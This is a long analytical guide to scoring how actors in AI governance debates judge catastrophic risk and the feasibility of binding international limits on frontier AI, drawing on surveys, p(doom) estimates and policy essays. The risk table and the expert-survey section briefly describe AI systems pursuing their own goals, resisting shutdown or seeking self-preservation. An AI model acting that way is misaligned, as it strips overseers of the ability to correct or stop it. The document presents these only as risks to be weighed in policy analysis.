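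The mapmakers also tend to have a stake in the debate. Gage's institute runs a "Progressive AI Lab" and advises campaign managers and organisers (Higher Ground Institute, *HGI AI Resource Guide*, 2026). In her earlier edition, she predicted that many more groups would join the AI Populists, whom she called the accountability wing of the progressive movement. Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving, a major player in his account, funds his employer. Thierer works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. His running list of publications (2022) includes slides from 2023 comparing "AI worldviews" and an article he co-wrote against AI safety treaties.

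Some authors describe camps to recommend a position outside them. Third Way's *An AI Agenda for a New Era* (2025) describes two opposing camps, then presents the think tank's own agenda as a new course. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise all three of their groups for dogmatism and propose a "pragmatic" approach that relies on the observed effects of AI. Readers may want to check whether people in the criticised camps would accept these descriptions.

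An author with a stake in the debate can still map it accurately. Gage reports that AI Populist groups targeted eleven candidates in the general election and all of them lost, which would be a flattering result for a progressive organiser. But she warns that most of the eleven were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than forty House seats, so it is hard to tell how much the groups contributed.

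### One actor on three maps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shows how much depends on the choice of map.

Gage's guide places him in the AI Safety faction. This correctly identifies his political allies, since he and other Anthropic staff gave money to the faction's campaign groups. But it doesn't show how divided the faction is about him: some members consider Anthropic their best hope, while others call it hypocritical for building the technology it warns about.

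Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three doctrines. He has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10–25%, which fits the extinction doctrine. They cite his essay on export controls for the dominance doctrine, including the hope that democracies can stay ahead and then negotiate from strength. In another essay, he imagines AI curing most diseases while the existing political and economic order survives, as in the replacement doctrine. The map brings out a tension in his thinking, but it can't show which of the three predictions guides his policy, although each suggests a different approach to other countries.

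Oldenburg and Papyshev don't classify Amodei, and he doesn't fit well into any of their groups. He shares MIRI's concern about catastrophe and some of Andreessen's hopes for science. A reader who put him in the existential risk group because of his fears might assume that he also wants MIRI's global halt, even though he runs a frontier AI company.

His proposals in July 2026 were more specific. According to Axios, he called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Testing would restrict domestic developers, while the controls would mainly hold back foreign competitors. Neither proposal shows whether he would accept international limits on Anthropic itself. A coder would need separate evidence on that question and could not rely on any of the three maps instead.

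### Whether labels harden the camps

Some researchers think sorting people into camps does harm even when the categories are roughly right. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), Bristow and colleagues argue that there is a false binary between "Ethics", which focuses on present harms such as bias, and "Alignment", which focuses on keeping advanced AI under control. Members of each camp disagree among themselves, many people belong to neither, and the two camps support many of the same policies. Both also worry about competitive pressure and unaccountable companies.

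Bristow and colleagues argue that the stereotypes can become self-fulfilling. People who hear that the other camp is hostile have less reason to talk to it. Those who privately agree with the other camp may keep quiet because they think they are alone, which makes each camp look more united than it is. Political parties could then adopt the two sides and turn a dispute about technology into another culture war. As a remedy, Bristow and colleagues suggest that people say publicly when they agree with the other camp and work with its members to test disputed claims.

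The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure whether labels make anyone more hostile. Hostility could also produce the labels, or both could result from competition for money and attention.

Labels can also mislead because writers define them differently. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, welcomes the collapse of the division between accelerationists and doomers, and describes doomers as people who demand extensive testing before companies release a model. Amodei fits that definition but not the stricter one in Vox, because he thinks catastrophe is possible, though far from certain.

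The case for keeping the names is that they refer to real coalitions. Justen's tribes have funders and hold meetings, whatever journalists call them. Names also make it possible to describe alliances that a simple division would miss. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after both progressives and Trump's populist allies opposed the ban. In November 2026, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, an issue on which Gage's AI Populists and MAGA Populists agree.

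In the 2024 Lawfare article *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner used the labels while trying to reduce the hostility between camps. They argued that "doomers" and ethicists were helping technology lobbyists by attacking each other. They pointed out that unlikely allies can have great influence in Washington, and urged the two camps to work together on policies both support.

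Camp names are most misleading when people use them to guess positions that nobody has checked. For example, a progressive senator and a populist conservative who both want to protect state AI laws may disagree completely about an international inspectorate. A coder can record that an actor belongs to a coalition, noting the issue it formed around and evidence such as a joint letter or shared funding, but should keep that record separate from the actor's scores.

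## Scoring perceived catastrophic risk

Perceived catastrophic risk is the dimension closest to what people mean by "doomer". It also has the most direct evidence, because many researchers and executives have put a number on their fears. People call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, 20% for Yoshua Bengio and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI. At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks the probability is effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

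A coder can't turn these figures directly into scores because they are not all answers to the same question. Amadori and colleagues give Hinton's figure as 50%, which may reflect a change of mind, a different question or both.

### Events, dates and conditions

People mean different things by "doom" when they estimate its probability. Dario Amodei gives a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). His estimate could include disasters that most people survive, while others estimate the chance of extinction alone.

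The definition of catastrophe can greatly change estimates of its probability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. In earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The forecasters were different people, but Saeri and colleagues think the stricter definition helps explain the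 gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also uses a strict threshold, the death of more than 10% of the world's population.

Dates matter just as much. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two recent estimates that look similar. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, unless governments regulate AI or developers agree to slow down. Suppose that Irving meant by 2100, and that the risk is the same every year. The yearly risk r is then the solution of

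(1 − r)⁷⁴ = 0.5 for Irving, so r ≈ 0.9%

(1 − r)³ = 0.3 for Williams, so r ≈ 33%

Williams would be describing a danger more than thirty times as great in any given year.

Williams's figure is also conditional on nobody regulating or slowing AI. Such conditions are especially important here because an overall p(doom) mixes perceived risk with perceived feasibility. For example, if the invented actors A and B both expected their governments to sign the treaty, A would state a p(doom) of 22% and B one of 58%, even though they are equally afraid of AI. It is better to score the risk an actor expects if the present competition between countries continues, which is the same for A and B. If an actor gives only an overall figure, the coder can use it but should lower the entry's confidence.

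Survey estimates can also be conditional. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, but the question asked them to suppose that AI could outperform humans at every task. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions adopted a doomer's perspective (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). The condition matters for anyone who doubts that AI this capable is coming. A researcher who answers 20%, but sees only a 25% chance that anyone will build such AI this century, has an overall estimate of about 5% for the risk from it.

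Each entry should record the event, the date and the condition along with the probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for extinction estimates and separates likelihood from severity. Expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the average loss if it happens. Two people who both estimate a 10% probability can want very different policies if one of them gives much more weight to future generations. The score for perceived risk covers only the probability.

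### Signed statements and risk language

Most politicians and companies never state a probability, so coders must rely on what they sign and say. The best-known statement is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It says reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that pollsters have since asked people whether they agree with the sentence, and that 70% of American voters did in July 2023, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

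Someone who sincerely signs the statement can't believe that the danger is imaginary, but they could put the probability of extinction at 2% or at 90%. Mild agreement also reveals little about how someone views the risk. In Field's survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

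Bengio's remark in July 2026 that science cannot guarantee against catastrophe is also weak evidence of how likely he thinks catastrophe is, because it fits any score except the lowest. The 20% he gave in 2023 is more precise but old.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts arguments against worrying about AI catastrophe, only some of which imply that catastrophe is unlikely. A speaker who says the danger is centuries away expects little risk this century. One who says that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions is talking about policy, and might privately put the risk at 15%. Others argue that nobody can assign a valid probability to an event with no precedent and no known mechanism. They have declined to give an estimate, so a coder should look for other evidence instead of entering a zero.

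Rankings of worries can mislead in a similar way. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, who were mostly worried about things other than existential threats. A researcher can worry more about disinformation this year and still think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

The anchors below refer to the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control by 2100 if the present competition continues.

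| Score | Stated probability | Language that earns the score without a number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1% | Says that catastrophe cannot or will not happen |
| 1 | 1% to under 10% | Says that it is possible but unlikely |
| 2 | 10% to 25% | Calls it a serious danger without saying how likely it is |
| 3 | Above 25%, up to 50% | Says that the chance is high |
| 4 | Above 50% | Expects it unless the world changes course |
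| No position found | None found | The coder searched and found no view on how likely it is |

The boundaries are conventions, and ten per cent is convenient because the 2023 researcher survey and Saeri and colleagues both report results at that level. A specific number takes priority over general language. A coder whose only evidence is a signature on the 2023 statement can enter a 2 with low confidence.

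On this scale LeCun scores 0, Bengio and Amodei score 2, and Yudkowsky scores 4. Hinton's two published figures would score 2 and 3. The coder should find out when Hinton gave each figure and what the question was, since averaging them could combine estimates of different events or from different years.

### Four dangers that call for different rules

Actors with the same score may fear different things. Some may fear that AI systems will escape human control, while others expect people to use obedient systems for mass murder. Still others are most concerned about the power AI gives its owners, or about the harm it already does. Coders should note which of these dangers an actor describes, because the remedies differ and sometimes conflict.

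| Danger | Example | Rules it points to | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An AI system pursues its own goals and resists shutdown | Limits on training, tests of dangerous abilities, means of shutting systems down | Yes |
| Misuse | A terrorist uses AI to design a biological weapon | Security for model weights, restrictions on access | Yes, if it could cause mass death |
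| Concentration of power | A company or government uses AI to entrench itself | Competition law, checks on governments, wider ownership | No, unless the actor also expects mass death |
| Present harms | Discrimination, fraud, false information | Consumer protection, liability, anti-discrimination law | No |

An actor who fears loss of control has a reason to want rules in every country that can build frontier AI, since a system that escapes in one country could threaten the others. An actor who fears misuse may be satisfied with keeping powerful models away from hostile states and criminals, which allied governments can attempt on their own. Fear of concentrated power can even be a reason to oppose a global authority, if the actor expects that authority to abuse its position.

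Saeri and colleagues' expert panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030, without new precautions, at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for concentration of power and about 17% for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people did not intend. The panel estimated that practical, cost-effective measures would lower these figures to 12%, 11% and 9%. The estimates are too uncertain to show which danger the panel feared most. They also can't be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one disaster could fall under several headings. The panel did not estimate that overall chance.

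An actor can score low on catastrophic risk and still support international rules. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) surveyed 29 European AI policy experts over two rounds in mid-2024. In the first round, 55% named concentration of power as a particular concern for democratic societies, and several said that near-term harms worried them more than existential risk. The panel still stressed the need for international governance as competition between countries grew. A coder who recorded only the panel's views on extinction would miss its reasons for wanting international governance.

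### What perceived risk predicts among the public

If perceived risk explained stances on international AI governance, people more afraid of AI would be more likely to favour international rules. The best test so far is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

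Respondents first rated AI on a scale from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). They also said whether AI needs regulation, and whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces its sovereignty. Lundgren and Tallberg call support for such cooperation "internationalism".

Respondents then took part in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varied the features of proposals for regulating AI. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Because the features varied at random, comparing how often people chose proposals with and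 without a feature shows how much that feature matters to them.

Across all seven countries, the percentage chance that a respondent chose a proposal was roughly

43.7 + 12.5 × safety − 2.9 × firms + 2.9 × international

where each word stands for 1 if the proposal has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. A proposal for international safety rules written by governments therefore had about a 59% chance of winning, while national rules written by firms to promote innovation had about a 41% chance. Safety mattered more than four times as much as the choice between national and international rules.

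The pooled result hides large differences between countries. The last three columns of the table give the change in percentage points when a proposal has the named feature instead of its alternative. "Uncertain" means the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

| Country | Average support for regulating AI, from 1 to 7 | Safety | Government | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
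| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| China | 5.59 | +1.3 (uncertain) | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0 (uncertain) | +1.6 (uncertain) | +5.4 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0 (uncertain) | +7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 (uncertain) |

Chinese respondents supported regulation most strongly but preferred it to be national, while Americans had no clear preference about the level. Participation by these two countries matters most for limits on frontier AI. International rules gained 5.0 points when the subject was warfare, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing.

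Perceived risk predicted support for regulation. After adjusting for country, age, education and other characteristics, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People midway between these views supported regulation slightly less than those who saw AI mainly as an opportunity, so the relationship isn't linear. In the experiment, people who saw AI as risky, thought its effects were unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation.

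Lundgren and Tallberg state in their supplement that perceived risk had less effect on whether people preferred national or international rules. They show the comparison in a graph but give no estimate or statistical test of the difference, so the effect on this preference may be small but not zero.

Internationalism predicted preferences for international AI rules better than perceived risk did. People who favoured international cooperation even with some loss of sovereignty clearly preferred international rules, while those who opposed it had almost no preference either way. Perceived risk and internationalism were also nearly uncorrelated (−0.09), and people who saw AI as riskier were, if anything, slightly less internationalist. This supports scoring risk and sovereignty as separate dimensions.

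Political ideology had little effect on any of the three choices and did not significantly predict support for regulation. People who trusted their government were more favourable to government regulation, and those who trusted the UN leaned slightly more towards international rules.

The experiment tests whether perceived risk predicts support for regulation better than it tests whether perceived risk predicts support for binding limits. A respondent who expects to lose a job to AI could rate it "always a risk" without fearing a catastrophe. The proposals concerned three uses of AI, and none would have restricted the training of frontier models. The preference for international rules also depended partly on question order. It was 2.8 points stronger when a subject came last than when it came first, a difference almost as large as the average effect. Inattentive respondents are less of a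 concern, because the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg kept only the 61% who passed a demanding attention check.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who perceived more risk were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some systems. Support was also higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies. Support for slowing or banning AI is closer to support for binding limits than a general wish for regulation is, but a person who wants a ban may want only their own government to impose it.

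### Experts and officials

Public opinion is a poor substitute for the views of the people who build AI or negotiate treaties. Even within Lundgren and Tallberg's sample, preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and preference for government rules 8.6 points stronger, among the 1,632 respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of these. The two groups showed no clear difference on international rules. The 1,632 were well-off members of the public, and few of them are likely to influence AI policy.

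For his survey, Field emailed 1,090 people with postgraduate experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 took part. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

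These beliefs were associated with preferences about how fast to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defines as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted AGI soon agreed more that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly (an average of 3.4 out of 5) than those who wanted it never to be developed (1.8). Field reports no question about international rules, so it is unclear whether someone who wants AGI "eventually, but not soon" would prefer a treaty, a national law or voluntary restraint by companies.

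Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. Those who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to think people overstate the risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Reading a short text on AI risk did not clearly change participants' views. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since the response rate was low. About one in ten participants were safety researchers, most of them from the same fellowship programme that funded the study.

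Saeri and colleagues asked experts about risk and about who should deal with it. The experts gave the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", a category that combines governments, regulators and standards bodies. The panel was worried about catastrophe and did not want to leave the problem to companies alone. The results don't show whether the most worried members favoured international bodies, because the category does not separate national from international authority and the published figures are averages for the whole panel.

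Officials who agree about risk can still disagree about policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar harms from AI, but in the 2023 survey, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate it. Both surveys are now old and concern domestic rules.

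The most recent evidence from people with foreign policy experience is a survey of American national security professionals, summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Many respondents had worked on defence or diplomacy, and 47% had experience in the Department of Defense, according to the institute's *AI and the future of national security*. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, supported the project.

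That finding combines two judgements: how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk American leadership is worth. An official who puts the risk at 5% and would tolerate 2% gives the same answer as one who puts it at 40% and would tolerate 30%, even though they score 1 and 3 on the scale above. Asking officials for the two numbers separately, and then whether they would support binding limits, would show whether perceived risk predicts support among people who might have to negotiate those limits.

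## Scoring belief that cooperation can work

Perceived feasibility measures how strongly someone believes that cooperation can work. An official who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% has a strong reason to want limits on frontier AI, but may still score low on feasibility and oppose a treaty because they expect a rival to break it.

An agreement on AI could be anything from a telephone hotline to a worldwide halt, and someone who thinks a hotline would be easy to agree on may still think a halt is hopeless. Scores are comparable only if they refer to the same agreement. Coders should therefore score the belief that binding limits on frontier AI covering both the United States and China can work, and record views on weaker or stronger agreements in a note.

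### Four beliefs behind the score

Confidence in such an agreement combines four beliefs: rival governments would agree to it, inspectors could verify compliance, other states could punish violations, and there is time to do all this before developers build the systems in question.

Whether a state would sign an agreement and whether it would comply are separate questions. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, has published the claim that Beijing strongly favours arms control for AI, partly because it intends to cheat while the rule of law makes the United States comply. Someone who holds this view is worried because they are confident that China would sign.

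Doubts about verification are often about technology, so they can change faster than doubts about a rival's motives. *Pacing the Frontier* stated in July 2026 that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately. The research organisation RAND has since recommended that the United States build technology to verify potential agreements, according to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

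Punishment can mean sanctions, sabotage or military force. An actor may be sure that inspectors would catch a cheater but equally sure that nobody would dare punish one that had nuclear weapons.

Coders are most likely to misread statements about time, because urgency can sound like confidence. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) starts from the observation that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. A person who expects superintelligence within a year may desperately want a treaty, but has less reason to expect one than somebody who thinks superintelligence is twenty years away.

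| Score | Stated chance that binding limits would hold | Language that earns the score without a number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 5% | Says that no such agreement could work |
| 1 | 5% to under 25% | Says that the odds are slim and expects the main obstacle to remain |
| 2 | 25% to under 50% | Says that it could work if a named obstacle were removed, such as the lack of a way to verify compliance |
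| 3 | 50% to 75% | Says that the means exist and that governments mainly lack the will |
| 4 | Above 75% | Expects governments to reach an agreement and keep it |
| No position found | None found | The coder searched and found no view on whether limits would hold |

As with perceived risk, coders will mostly rely on the last column. Useful evidence includes statements about a rival's interests or record, what inspectors could detect, which penalties would work and how long negotiations would take. A call for a treaty doesn't count, and neither does "China won't slow down if we do", which concerns a pause by one country alone. Insults are weak evidence, because a speaker can call a government a dictatorship and still expect it to keep a bargain that suits it.

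### How much confidence a deal requires

The invented actors A and B had identical fears but wanted opposite policies. A slightly fuller model, again with illustrative numbers, shows how much confidence in a deal an actor needs at a given level of fear.

Let q be the chance that the deal holds, r the risk of catastrophe without it and s the risk with it. Let d be the extra risk if the deal fails, for instance because a rival cheats and gains a lead, and c the cost of trying, expressed as an equivalent amount of risk. Seeking a deal is worthwhile if

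q(r − s) > (1 − q)d + c

The left side is the expected benefit of success, and the right side is the expected harm from failure plus the cost of trying. Solving for q gives

q > (d + c) / (r − s + d)

With r = 0.20, s = 0.05, d = 0.10 and c = 0.01, the threshold for q is 0.11/0.25 = 0.44. Two people who both score 2 for perceived risk can therefore disagree about the deal. One who puts q at 0.3 weighs a benefit of 0.045 against a loss of 0.08 and opposes it, while one who puts q at 0.6 weighs 0.09 against 0.05 and supports it.

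Fear still matters because it moves the threshold. If r is 0.40 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 0.24 and both people support the deal. If r is 0.10, the threshold rises to about 0.73 and both oppose it. When r is below 0.06, even certain compliance wouldn't make the deal worthwhile. Anyone forecasting support therefore needs both scores and can't just add them, because the effect of one depends on the other.

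Inspections deter cheating, which raises q, and reveal it early, which lowers d. If d fell to 0.03, the threshold would drop to about 0.22. The person who puts q at 0.3 would then support the deal even if their estimate of q hadn't changed.

The model treats all failures alike, although a deal that nobody signs does less damage than one that a rival signs and secretly breaks. Let g be the chance that rivals agree and k the chance that they keep the deal once they have agreed, so that q = gk. If failed talks cost only c, the condition becomes

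g[k(r − s) − (1 − k)d] > c

Suppose two people both put q at 0.27. One thinks that rivals probably won't sign but would keep their word if they did (g = 0.3, k = 0.9). The left side is then 0.0375, well above c, so talks are worth trying. The other thinks that rivals would probably sign and then cheat (g = 0.9, k = 0.3). The left side is then −0.0225, so this person should refuse talks even if c were zero. Coders should therefore record the four beliefs next to the overall score.

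Agreements can also do some good while a party is violating them. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a large scale. Even so, only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. A person who expects similar partial success from an AI treaty would choose a low d, unless they think that one secret project could kill everyone.

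### Four positions compared

In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anybody builds superhuman AI with present methods. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is central to the draft because MIRI assumes that the parties won't trust each other.

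In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that verification is hard, and that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is particularly difficult. But he thinks waiting is worse, and compares it to driving towards a cliff in fog. He also warns that trying to stay ahead of China might leave only a couple of months for safety work.

MIRI is unusually explicit about punishment. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that saving humanity would justify limited military action against a state that refused to comply, and even war if that state escalated. The page cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States, while an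 AI treaty would have to restrain China and the United States themselves. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that experts also disagree about whether nuclear arms control is a helpful comparison at all.

The same website has *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which describes what major governments could do if they recognised the danger. MIRI scores a 3, with low confidence, because of that condition. It thinks governments have the means to act, but the draft doesn't predict that they will.

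Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the danger seriously but came to the opposite conclusion, calling the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" in his June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He argued that any government worried enough to negotiate would also realise that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and so would be too tempted to break out of an agreement. He wanted democracies to build a comfortable lead first. They could then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted safety and non-proliferation rules.

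Aschenbrenner's doubts are therefore about deals between near-equals. He scores 1, but the entry is two and a half years old, so a coder should look for later statements before treating it as his current view.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also reject a voluntary halt. They think people would probably lose control of AI if they let it improve itself at full speed. But they argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, and that states would break it unless somebody threatened force.

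Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. They could start with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this threat already exists and could delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

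Their plan still leaves room for agreements. They want everyone to formally agree that nobody will fortify data centres against attack. States would also have a reason to accept inspections, because a rival that could see inside a harmless project would be less likely to sabotage it. AI systems might eventually do these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. Much later, if relations improved, states could jointly supervise a slow path to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues score 2 because they think limits could work only if backed by a credible threat.

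Amodei's position depends on the agreement in question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A day after publishing the essay, he suggested talks with China about a "speed limit", according to Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026). He argued that no government wants bioterrorism, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated while pointing thousands of missiles at each other.

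In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He has also said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last (EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*). He scores 2 for binding limits, with medium confidence, because he thinks coordination may be possible but considers verification a serious obstacle. A note should record that he is more sceptical about a halt.

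Some of what Amodei wants does not require China's consent. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the usual objection about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. In the model, a larger lead means a smaller d, so a person can support some restraint while expecting little cooperation from Beijing.

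| Actor | Date of evidence | Score | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | November 2025 to May 2026 | 3 | Governments recognising the danger |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 1 | Democracies winning a clear lead first |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | April 2025 | 2 | A credible threat of sabotage |
| Amodei | September to November 2026 | 2 | Solving the problem of verification |

### Holding two narratives at once

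Milton Mueller described the global-action and race narratives in his August 2026 essay for the Internet Governance Project, and he thinks the US government spent the summer trying to follow both. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that praised light regulation but asked companies to show security agencies their most powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and it lifted the restriction on 30 June.

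Mueller finds the letter *Pacing the Frontier* just as confused. He argues that an international effort to slow AI would need China's participation, yet Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. He says Anthropic signed the letter, but the signatories were individual employees.

Chip controls don't necessarily rule out a deal. They could widen the American lead, which would make a broken deal less dangerous, and the US could offer to lift them in negotiations. But they could also make China less willing to agree, so anyone who supports both chip controls and a deal should explain why China would still sign.

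Mueller himself prefers a third narrative, in which AI develops under market constraints and China and the United States are interdependent parts of one digital economy. The right entry for his perceived feasibility is "no position found", because trade in chips and software is weak evidence of whether states would keep binding limits.

### Infeasibility as an excuse

People who don't want an agreement have a motive for calling it impossible. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. A sincere observer can also expect self-interest to prevent a slowdown. Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could prevent one, as he writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

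To judge whether an actor's doubt is sincere, a coder can check whether the actor wants to remove the obstacle it complains about. An actor that sincerely doubts that verification can work should support research on it and be able to say what evidence would change its mind. If the actor raises a new obstacle whenever an old one is removed, the doubt was probably an excuse.

Amodei does fairly well on this test, since he wants independent evaluators in every frontier company and Anthropic has begun working with some. But evaluators in American companies can't tell Washington what Chinese companies are doing. He also opposes a pause because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely, so he might still oppose one if verification became easy. Better verification seems more likely to affect his view of a speed limit.

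Optimism can also be an excuse. A company can promise to slow down if all its rivals do, and it gives up nothing as long as it expects them to refuse.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Whether cooperation is feasible also depends on what powerful people say about it. Suppose two governments will each keep a deal only if they think the other is at least 44% likely to keep it. Both start at 50% and comply. Then a senior official announces that the other side always cheats, and both estimates fall to 40%. Both governments abandon the deal, and the official's prediction comes true because of the announcement.

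A reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), makes a similar complaint about Amodei. The writer, a freelance policy adviser, thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The writer cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders.

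So far, hostile language has not prevented all cooperation. By mid-September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a hotline is much easier to agree on than binding limits, and neither side loses much if the other misuses it.

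Deterrence also depends on communication. Hendrycks and colleagues say each state's readiness to sabotage dangerous projects must be common knowledge, or a rival could misread an attack and escalate.

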